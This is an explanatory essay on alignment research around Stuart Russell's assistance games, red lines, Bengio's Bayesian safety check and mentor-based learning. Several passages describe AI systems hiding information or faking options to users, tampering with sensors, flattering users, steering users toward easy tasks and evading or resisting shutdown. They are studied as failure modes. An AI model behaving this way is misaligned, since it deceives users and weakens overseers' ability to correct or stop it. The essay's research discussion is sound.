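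### Two reasons for the same choice

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many of the difficulties of learning rewards from data also apply to CIRL. Most kinds of data can't single out one reward function, even in infinite amounts, a problem researchers call non-identifiability.

Suppose a woman can drive to work along the river or through town, and the river road is both faster and prettier. Under one reward function she cares only about time, and under another she cares only about the view. Under either one, she takes the river road every morning. A machine that starts by giving each reward function a probability of 50 percent will still give each 50 percent after watching her for a thousand mornings. If the city then opens a tunnel that is faster than the river road but has no view, her past choices don't show whether the machine should recommend it.

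A machine in an assistance game can resolve this ambiguity by asking her. She could also teach it by taking a slow, scenic detour one day, since she knows it is trying to learn. An assistance game therefore handles this kind of ambiguity better than a method that only observes her.

Other ambiguities can't be resolved by asking more questions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann about people who might be acting against their own preferences. Someone who always picks what she likes best behaves exactly like someone with the opposite tastes who always picks what she likes least. Preferring the simpler model of how people decide doesn't rule out the second explanation. Asking her doesn't rule it out either, because her answer is also behavior, and someone who perversely chooses what she likes least might answer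 the same way.

Only an assumption about how people make decisions can settle this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower. A machine could then recognize that a person's plan had failed, and would give more weight to decisions that people had thought about for longer. The assumption is reasonable, but a regulator would have to trust it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many reward-learning methods are highly sensitive to such assumptions, and that people usually can't tell what a learned reward function rewards by reading it. That is a serious defect in a specification that is meant to be auditable.

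### Asking compared with blocking

A machine that is unsure of its objective may take a risk that a red line forbids. Suppose the machine is 95 percent sure that an action is worth +10 to its user, and assigns a 5 percent probability to a harm worth −100. Acting at once yields 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, so a machine that can't ask will act. If asking reveals the truth but lowers the value by 1, it yields 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 on average, because the user stops the harmful action, so an assistance-game machine asks when it can. A red line that permits a risk of one in a million per action forbids the machine to act unasked even when it can't ask, since 5 percent is 50,000 times the limit.

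The assistance game and the red line lead to different decisions at lower probabilities. If the machine assigns the harm a probability of 0.5 percent, acting yields 9.45 and asking yields 8.95. The assistance-game machine therefore acts, although the risk is 5,000 times what the red line permits. It asks only when the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm is greater than the loss from asking. In this example, that means a probability above 1 percent.

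Someone could make the machine as cautious as the red line by valuing the harm at −1 million instead of −100. It would then ask whenever the probability was above one in a million. So far, a red line looks like an assistance game with one very large penalty written in by hand.

But if the machine's prior gives the harm zero probability, acting seems to yield 10 and asking only 9, so the machine acts. If the action is harmful, the user loses 100. A larger penalty makes no difference, because the machine multiplies it by zero. A correctly defined red line still blocks the action, as long as the check doesn't depend on the machine's beliefs. A verifier that used the machine's own estimate would calculate a risk of zero and approve the action.

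| Machine's probability for the harm | Is there a red line against it? | Assistance-game machine without red lines | Red line without an assistance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Yes | Asks | Blocks |
| 0.5 percent | Yes | Acts | Blocks |
| Zero, wrongly | Yes | Acts | Blocks |
| 5 percent | No | Asks | Allows |

The last row is the strongest case for uncertainty about human objectives. A household robot that is about to throw away a box of letters from its user's dead father won't break any law that anyone is likely to write. But if it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that she treasures them, it asks her first. A red line helps only if somebody foresaw the harm, defined it correctly and built a world model that includes it. An assistance game works without a list of harms, but it needs a prior that gives the harm enough probability to matter and a user who can recognize the harm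 when the machine asks.

Her permission may also be too weak as evidence to satisfy a strict red line. If she wrongly approves one in every 1,000 harmful actions she is asked about, then about 53 of every million actions she approves will be harmful. That rate hardly matters for a machine that maximizes expected value. But to lower it to one in a million, she would have to wrongly approve only about one in every 53,000 harmful actions, which would be hard for anyone who answers such questions all day.

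### Being unsure about the world

Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would also be explicitly uncertain, but mainly about how the world works. It would try to explain the world instead of acting in it, by weighing many theories against the data. A company could then use it to check the actions of a less trustworthy AI agent.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out what a safety check on an AI's actions could guarantee. It assumes that the check has several theories to consider and that one is right, but nobody knows which. If the check follows the majority of theories, it may miss a danger that the correct one predicts. If it uses the highest estimate of danger from any theory, it will never underestimate the danger, but a single bad theory can block every action. The paper proposes using the highest estimate among the theories that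 are still plausible.

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, given the data so far. Under these theories, the chance that an action does harm is zero, 0.1 percent and 40 percent respectively. The average risk is about 0.4 percent, which would be acceptable under a limit of 1 percent. But the cautious estimate is 40 percent, so the check rejects the action.

Which theories count as plausible depends on two numbers. The first, *δ*, is the largest acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. The second, *α*, must be smaller than *δ* times the prior probability of the true theory. The check ranks the theories by their current probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least *α* times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the highest risk under any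 of the kept theories is at least as high as the real risk, for every action and at every time.

If the true theory has a prior probability of 1 percent and *δ* is 5 percent, *α* has to be below 0.05 percent. The check then keeps all three theories in the example. The proof works because the true theory produced the data, so the data are unlikely to count heavily against it. With these numbers, the true theory's probability has at least a 95 percent chance of never falling below 0.05 percent.

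The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The true theory is one of those under consideration, and its prior probability is above zero. The list of theories may be infinite, but it must be possible to number them.
- The machine calculates the probabilities exactly. In practice a neural network would have to estimate them, and the agent might learn to exploit its mistakes.
- Harm is a yes-or-no event, and every theory gives a probability for it.

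The first assumption raises the same problem as the zero in the worked comparison. A check that gives no weight to the true theory can miss a danger, just as a machine with a bad prior over objectives can. Developers also have to choose *α* without knowing which theory is true, and so without knowing its prior probability. If there are a billion equally likely theories and *δ* is 5 percent, *α* has to be below one in 20 billion. Almost any theory that predicts disaster could then block an action.

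A version of the theorem for independent observations from an unchanging source doesn't require choosing *α*. It shows that the cautious estimate will eventually be high enough, but not how many observations that takes. It also assumes that the world doesn't change as the agent acts, which is rarely true when the agent does anything important.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated ten-lever slot machine that explodes if it pays out too much. An agent had up to 25 pulls, and there were 1,024 theories about which features of a lever made it pay. In 10,000 games per setting, a very small *α* made the check reject almost everything, so the agent rarely blew up and won little. With *α* close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the check did about as well as averaging the theories, and sometimes it led to more explosions and less reward. With so many theories,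 the theorem guarantees nothing once *α* is above roughly one in 1,000. The experiment did not show that the method can be cautious and useful at the same time.

This approach still involves uncertainty about what people want. If people describe harm in ordinary language, the theories can differ about what the description means as well as about the facts. Harm might be something that happens to people under one theory and whatever the sensors record as harm under another. As long as the sensors work, no observation favors either theory. But the check doesn't have to choose between them, because it keeps both if *α* is small enough. If tampering with the sensors is harmful under the first theory, the check can then reject the first attempt to tamper.

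An assistance-game machine in that position would average the two readings or ask somebody, whereas the cautious check blocks the action. Blocking is safer if nobody is available to answer, but it gives the machine no way to find out that the action was harmless.

### A guarantee for a machine that asks

Russell has worked on a third approach, in which a machine learns by asking a mentor for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most methods with mathematical guarantees learn by trying everything. That is fine for a program that recommends films, but a surgical robot can't make up for killing a patient by doing well afterwards.

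Small risks add up over many steps, so the measure of safety is the chance of getting through a whole series of decisions without a catastrophe. The machine never learns how risky an action was. It can only ask a mentor, who shows it what she would do in the current situation.

Their first result is that, in general, a machine that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. To prove this, they divide the possible situations into many small groups. In each group, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one group doesn't help in another. A machine that seldom asks has to guess in most groups. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but there are enough of them to make a catastrophe almost certain.

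The guarantee requires two further assumptions. The mentor's way of choosing actions must belong to a known class that a machine could learn if mistakes were harmless. And what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in a very similar one, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Their algorithm then works like this:

1. It keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor.
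2. It asks the mentor at random from time to time, and updates the weights.
3. Before it acts, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the action it is considering.
4. If it finds none that is similar enough, it asks.

As the number of steps grows, the machine's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

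This is closer to Russell's original idea than anything in the paper on guaranteed safe AI. The machine doesn't know what counts as a catastrophe, and it defers to a person in unfamiliar situations. But it has no probability distribution over what that person wants. Plaut and colleagues avoided one because a prior must include something close to the truth and the calculations are often intractable. Since the machine never observes the risks, its behavior doesn't depend on them, and the guarantee holds for every pattern of risk that satisfies local generalization.

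In the worked comparison, a machine whose prior ruled out the harm acted without asking. This algorithm would still ask if the situation was unfamiliar, but it would fail if a dangerous situation looked like a familiar safe one. For example, an assistant might have deleted a hundred old, backed-up folders with its mentor's approval. If the next folder has no backup and the assistant's measure of similarity ignores backups, it will delete the folder without asking. The theorem assumes that such cases don't occur, but an engineer can't assume that about a real system.

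A robot that never moves would usually avoid disaster, so a robot must also do its job well. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), again including Russell, extend the guarantee to cover this. They illustrate the difficulty with a machine that faces two doors, one leading to heaven and the other to hell, with no way back from either. Without help, no learning method can do better than guessing. They prove that if the machine can ask a mentor for help, its average reward approaches the mentor's, even if some mistakes are permanent and it never sees the same situation twice.

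The machine has to ask a very large number of questions. If one number is enough to describe a situation, the formula gives roughly 32,000 questions in a million steps, ignoring constant factors. With ten numbers, it gives more than half a million, and the machine would need about 10⁴⁴ steps before it asked only 1 percent of the time. A camera image contains millions of numbers. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, though they expect that giving the machine data to start with could greatly reduce the number of questions. They also point out that the algorithm needs to measure similarity perfectly, and nobody knows how to build a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

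The machine is also only as safe as its mentor. If an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, the 2024 paper suggests that "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether". That advice is sensible for a surgical robot but less helpful for the systems Russell worries about most, which may do things that no person could demonstrate.

### What if there is no preference to find?

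Tan Zhi-Xuan, the lead author of "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment", also contributed to the paper on guaranteed safe AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept, citing the CIRL paper, that a machine unsure what to maximize may avoid some bad incentives. But they think human preferences are the wrong target, however carefully a machine learns them.

One of their examples is a person who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them, since a slightly higher salary abroad might not settle her choice. In that case, no single scale of value describes her. An assistance game assumes that such a scale exists and represents it with the parameter *θ*, so if no value of *θ* fits her, every prior over *θ* leaves out the truth.

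People also work out many of their preferences from their reasons and values when they have to choose. If the machine asks her which country she prefers, it may treat her answer as a report of an existing preference, when the question helped create that preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that whether a system satisfies expressed preferences doesn't show whether it respects people's agency or shapes what they want. In his July 2024 talk, Russell said that politicians already satisfy people's preferences by manipulating them, and "we don't need machines to do that". He sees this as a problem for research on assistance games to solve, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see it as a reason to aim for something other than satisfying preferences.

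Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a way to get deference without uncertainty about objectives. Suppose an assistant scores 10 for an easy task and 4 for a hard one, and tries to maximize its total. It then has a reason to talk its user into giving it easy tasks. To avoid this, they would follow Thornley's work and give the assistant preferences only between outcomes in which the user sets the same tasks at the same times. It would still try to do each task well, but it would have no preference about which task came next. Thornley uses a similar idea to build agents that neither seek nor resist shutdown. Unlike the confident robot in the off-switch game, this assistant could be sure what each task requires and still not mind if the user interrupted it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer such preferences at scale.

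The target they propose is the set of standards that go with a system's social role, which the people it affects should negotiate. A tutor, for example, should help a student learn, even if the student would rather have her essay written for her. Zhi-Xuan's contribution to the paper on guaranteed safe AI is less surprising in this light, because the specifications in that paper are meant to express society's criteria and not one user's wishes. A red line against breaking into computers is also a standard of this kind, because no user can waive it, however much they want the attack.

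But "be a good tutor" is about as hard to turn into a formal specification as "do what she wants". People disagree about what a role requires, and a system has to act before those disagreements are settled. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention formal methods that weight competing moral arguments, partly to keep a system from becoming dogmatic. A verifier could in principle use the result as a distribution over specifications.

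The system would then be unsure about the standard instead of about the user, and it might have to ask someone else. For example, if a tutoring program is unsure whether rewriting a student's paragraph counts as doing her homework for her, it would need to ask her teacher, because the student can only tell it what she would like.

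## Is work on assistance games still going on, and did its other advocates move too?

Researchers have kept working on assistance games. Russell co-authored several papers on them while he was campaigning for red lines, and other researchers applied the idea to language models. The new work partly answers an old doubt about whether anyone could solve such games outside toy problems, but it does much less to show that the resulting machines would be safe.

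### Building houses in Minecraft

Most earlier assistance games had ten or fewer possible objectives, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets up a far larger one in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person builds a house to a plan, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Russell and Dragan co-wrote the paper.

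The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. Both players score +1 when a move brings the building a step closer to the plan and −1 when a move takes it a step further away. Over 10⁴⁰⁰ plans are possible, although the houses in the experiment came from a much smaller collection that people had built for an earlier study.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the assistant learned to build almost nothing. An untrained assistant mostly guesses wrong, so the clearest signal it got was that building loses points. Rewarding it only for its own moves helped a little, but the result is no longer an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could have a reason to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

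Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess and Go by simulating possible moves before choosing one. An assistant can't simulate an assistance game directly, because the score and the person's next move depend on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both. For each location, the network estimates how likely the plan is to contain each kind of block.

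These estimates make the assistant cautious without an explicit rule for caution. If it is 70 percent sure that a brick belongs somewhere, placing one is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 40 percent, placing one loses 0.2 points on average, so waiting is better (ignoring later effects). The trained assistant would dig out the foundation once the person had outlined it. It also learned from corrections. After it built some walls too high, the person removed one block and the assistant removed the others.

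Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person to train the assistant. A simulated builder trained purely to score well finished about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, whereas real people finished 25 percent. Assistants trained with such builders did worst. The best assistants trained with a model that finished 26 percent in the same time. It combined planning with imitation of five real people, recorded over 18 building sessions.

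The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One learned to predict a builder's next move, and the other also learned to imitate an expert human assistant. In a separate study, sixteen people each built the same house alone and with three different assistants, without knowing which assistant was which.

| Assistant | Moves the simulated person had to make | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness, rated by real people (1 to 5) |
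|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to predict moves | 240 | 2% | – |
| Also trained to imitate an expert | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

This is good evidence that the approach can work with a huge number of possible objectives and with real people. But the comparison doesn't include RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues thought would be hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft. The game also lacks most of the difficulties that worried Russell. The person's objective never changes, and she can see it on the screen as a transparent blueprint. The assistant has no off switch to resist, and the worst it can do is put a block in the wrong place.

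### When an ideal assistant hides things

The original theory assumed that both players see the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, again including Russell, drop that assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) and ask whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever hide information from her.

In one of their examples, an assistant tries to install software, succeeds half the time, and can choose whether to record the result. The user then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a record, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she does better by not running it and getting 0. With a record, she runs it only when the software works, which is worth 0.5 on average. The ideal assistant therefore records the result even when the installation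 fails. Earlier research had found that RLHF can reward a system for hiding error messages, because people give better ratings when they don't see any.

Russell made a similar point in his July 2024 talk. A child can tidy his room by shoving everything under the bed, Russell said, but that doesn't happen in this game. He added that other failures do, and Emmons and colleagues find three reasons for an assistant to hide things:

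- **It knows something it can't say.** A user picks one of several versions of a program from a list, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. If it can't send her a message, the best thing it can do is remove the incompatible ones from the list.
- **It wants to learn what she prefers.** She has to choose between two computers that are both poor at graphics work. The assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, to see whether she picks it, and uses the answer when it chooses for her later.
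- **She makes mistakes.** One of two settings is better, by either 1 point or 7, and she errs more often when the difference is small. A full manual tells her the exact difference, and a summary tells her only which setting is better. With the noisy decision rule from the off-switch paper, she averages about 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

The first case is only a helpful filter. If she knows how the assistant filters the list, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. The second case is harder to accept. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about the world. But real users don't know that policy, and most would call a faked menu a lie.

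Emmons and colleagues prove that the first two reasons disappear if the user and the assistant can tell each other everything they know without effort and understand each other perfectly. They expect the problem to persist in practice, because communication takes effort and people misunderstand. The game can reward an assistant for faking a menu, so people who want one that never does this may have to impose that rule from outside, as they would a red line.

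Such games are also much harder to solve than CIRL in general, because both players can now have private information about the world.

### Learning to work together

The original theory lets the human and the robot agree on their policies beforehand. This matters because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out, what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the human's whole policy, not just the action. When the woman in the CIRL example makes one paperclip and one staple, the robot can infer she is nearly indifferent between the two only if it knows she would have made two staples had she cared more about staples.

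Real users and products have to work out such conventions as they go. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, studies a human and an assistant who play the same kind of game repeatedly. The human can see something about the world that the assistant can't, and the assistant observes only her actions. The paper gives the first provably efficient methods for the two to learn to cooperate.

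In the long run, the two players are guaranteed to do at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, as well as the best pair of policies. Over *T* rounds, their total shortfall from that level grows no faster than about *T*^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks at least as fast as about 1/*T*^(1/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that average is at most a tenth after 10,000 rounds and a hundredth after 100 million. If both players can see the same string of random numbers, the total grows no faster than about *T*^(1/2), and the average is at most a hundredth after 10,000 rounds.

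This is progress on coordination, but the human has to follow an algorithm too. The result also guarantees only average performance, so it would offer little reassurance where a single round could be disastrous.

### Language models that ask

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models on assistance games instead of RLHF. One model would play a user with a task, the assistant would chat with it without being told the task, and another model would judge at the end whether the task was done. This would encourage the assistant to ask questions, because its score would depend on the whole conversation rather than on one pleasing reply. The assistant would also gain less from fooling the user, since the judge would have the user's actual task, but it would still score higher if it could fool the judge.

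Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the theory to existing language models without any further training. Their method, REVOIR, works like this:

1. The language model writes down several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each one fits the conversation.
2. It drafts some questions, imagines how the user would answer if each guess were right, and estimates how much better its response would then be.
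3. It asks a question if the expected improvement is worth the trouble to the user. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose an assistant is 60 percent sure which of two reports its user wants summarized (the numbers are invented). The right summary is worth 1 to her, minus 0.1 if she has to answer a question or correct a mistake first. If the assistant gets only one attempt, guessing is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.9, so it should ask. If she can correct a wrong guess, guessing is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so it should guess.

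Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous questions from a set of 2,000. When users could correct the assistant, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods in that comparison. Language models that reason at length before answering did not adjust well. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications, and its answers did not consistently improve.

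The second test was a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects, where the assistant had to cook meals for a user with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. A model that other researchers had trained to ask good questions satisfied 44 percent of the preferences. When REVOIR could consult examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 percent for new users and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Without the examples, it satisfied about 50 percent. An assistant that always asked satisfied roughly the same share, but asked eleven times as many questions.

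A company could probably add something like REVOIR to a chatbot fairly soon, since it runs on existing models. But language models simulated all the users in these tests. Human annotators agreed with the simulated users' decisions to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, and in the kitchen it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking.

Going ahead and waiting for a correction is sensible for a summary, but much less so for an email that can't be unsent. REVOIR can account for this difference only if the language model rates the mistake as serious. The same opaque model proposes the guesses, scores them, simulates the user's answers and judges the results. If it never generates the right guess, it may not ask. REVOIR therefore makes a language model behave more like the machine Russell wanted, but it doesn't give anyone a way to prove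 what the model will do.

AssistanceZero has a similar limitation, because it relies on a neural network to estimate what the person wants. Neither system is close to replacing today's chatbots with something a regulator could certify as safe.

### What Russell says about it now

In his July 2024 talk, Russell said he had spent more than a decade looking for a mathematically defined problem with a guarantee that people would be happy with the result, however well a machine solved it. Assistance games were still his answer, and he thought the guarantee could be proved "under certain assumptions".

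He also said researchers still needed to understand how real people depart from rationality, and how to handle many people and many machines at once. He expected machines that were all solving assistance games to cooperate rather than interfere with each other, but said nobody had properly formulated this claim, let alone proved it.

In October 2026, The Information published an interview with Russell under the headline "Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible". InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports a narrower claim than that headline, which could have made it seem that he had given up. The Ukrainian headline says that *full* alignment is impossible. Russell said he had first used the term "alignment" for AI's objectives in 2014 and now regretted it, because it had led people to think that the only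 solution was a machine that knows exactly what they want and helps them get it. He called that unattainable.

That has been Russell's position since *Human Compatible*, and it is why he proposed machines that are unsure what people want. InternetUA also reports that he rejected the idea that engineers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself. In the same interview he called for compulsory state certification of AI models before release, so he was evidently still making both arguments.

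He made the older argument again in Estonia in November. According to ERR Novaator's summary, he believes chatbots tend to flatter because their training rewards them for giving the answers people hope for, even false ones. His remedy would be an AI system that is never completely certain of its objective and that, when it lacks knowledge, acts in the interests of all humanity, not just its user's.

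This is a plausible remedy for flattery, because a machine that treats a user's approval as only one clue to what she wants has less incentive to tell her pleasant falsehoods. But chatbots also give false answers because they have the facts wrong, and uncertainty about what the user wants won't correct those errors. Acting for all humanity would also require working out how to serve many people at once.

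According to the Estonian summary, he now also wants a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous model can't crack, disable or escape by copying itself. Such a code has to work on machines that nobody designed to accept being switched off, unlike the machine in the off-switch game, which is designed to defer to humans.

Russell told ERR Novaator that he also still hopes for a different kind of AI. He compared training neural networks to wiring circuits by hand, which people stopped doing once they had general-purpose computers and could write programs. Getting a machine to learn programs is difficult because even a small change usually breaks them. He would like to see programming languages in which small changes improve a program gradually, and he thinks universities exist for this sort of research, since they don't have to rush a product to market.

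### Where the others went

Russell's move towards red lines and proof is well documented, but there is less evidence that the advocates of assistance games moved as a group. Of the four people who wrote the CIRL paper (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell), only Russell co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI. Dragan is thanked in its acknowledgements, which suggests that she helped in some way but not that she endorses the programme. Most of Russell's core co-authors on that paper came from other fields, such as formal methods and physics.

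Hadfield-Menell has continued to work on the original problem. In 2025 he and three colleagues wrote a paper on how an AI agent can infer a person's goals from open-ended conversation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite it as part of the theory they build on.

Dragan has worked on both assistance games and an alternative to them. Besides AssistanceZero, she co-wrote *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), about assistants that try to increase people's ability to bring about the changes they want, which researchers call empowerment. She and her co-authors argue that assistants trained on an estimate of what somebody wants often finish the task when they should leave the important decisions to that person. A coding assistant designed their way might write the routine lines and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

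In a study with 18 people, 78 percent preferred the empowering assistant to a strong alternative. The assistant made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31 percent higher rate. Ellis and colleagues trained it on existing text, without asking anyone for feedback. Like an assistance game, the method aims to leave people in control, but the assistant doesn't need a probability distribution over their objectives. Helping someone break into a computer would empower him too, so the method gives the assistant no reason to refuse, and a red line would still be useful there.

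Dragan also took a post in AI safety at Google DeepMind. Rohin Shah, another Berkeley researcher who had helped develop the theory of assistance games, had taken one there well before ChatGPT came out, so his move can't have been a response to it. In any case, a job at an AI company is weak evidence of a person's view of red lines. OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, signed the Global Call.

Michael Cohen, who with Bengio, Russell and others proposed the ban on long-term planning agents, is closer to the campaigners. But that ban covers a type of system regardless of what it does, whereas a behavioral red line prohibits particular actions by any system. The argument for the ban is also based on the limits of testing, not the difficulty of defining safety.

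Tan Zhi-Xuan's work shows that researchers don't divide neatly into two camps. Zhi-Xuan contributed to the paper on guaranteed safe AI, led the paper arguing that human preferences are the wrong target, and then co-wrote the paper on REVOIR, in which an assistant asks people what they want.
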